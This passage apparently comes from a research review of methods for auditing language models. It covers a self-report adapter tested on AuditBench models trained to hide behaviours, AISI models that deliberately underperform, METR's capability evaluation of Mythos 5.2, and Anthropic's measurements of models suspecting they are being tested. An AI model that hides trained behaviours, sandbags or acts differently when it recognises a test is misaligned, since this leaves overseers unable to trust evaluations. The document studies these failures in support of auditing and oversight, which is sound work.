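Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator could use the adapter before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for activation oracles. The gain over the next-best method is modest given the resources the adapter requires, but asking a model about itself worked better here than having another model read its activations.

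Results were weaker in cases that more closely resemble latent knowledge. When Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter on a base model that already had a hidden behaviour, 8 to 10% of responses revealed it, compared with 22 to 26% when they added the behaviour afterwards and 0% without an adapter. The lower figures are probably the better guide, because a behaviour from a model's original training would also be in the base model.

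The adapter also failed to identify when AISI's two deliberately underperforming models held back. It mentioned some kind of underperformance in 33.0% of its responses about them, but also in 15.8% of its responses about AuditBench models that weren't underperforming. Such a report is therefore only about twice as likely when the model is underperforming. If one model in 100 underperforms, a single report raises the probability that a given model is underperforming from 1% to about 2%.

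Shenoy and colleagues believe the adapter brings out self-knowledge that the model already has, since even the smallest type of adapter works to some extent. That seems plausible for the correct reports of behaviours that were never in the adapter's training data. It doesn't fit the false reports, because on models with no special behaviour the adapter tended to describe behaviours from its own training. The adapter also learned to report how a model behaves, so its success is little evidence that such a tool could report facts a model knows but doesn't state.

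### What developers report in 2026

Published evaluations rely heavily on what a model does when given a task. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, assessed how well it could do AI research. METR judged it a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its performance on one such task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information that Anthropic provided in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Success on a checkable task is good evidence that a model has an ability, but these sources don't show how many examples it would take to bring out an ability that the model didn't display.

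Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they suspect a test. It reports the results in the system card, the document it publishes about a model's tests. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour test, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the suspicion to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little information about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

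Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger, and that its models may recognize tests more often, than the company believes. Both are reasons to doubt an upper limit based on low test scores. Learning curves from fine-tuning on covert tasks would be useful additional evidence, especially if the training examples included the tasks a model would have most reason to fail.
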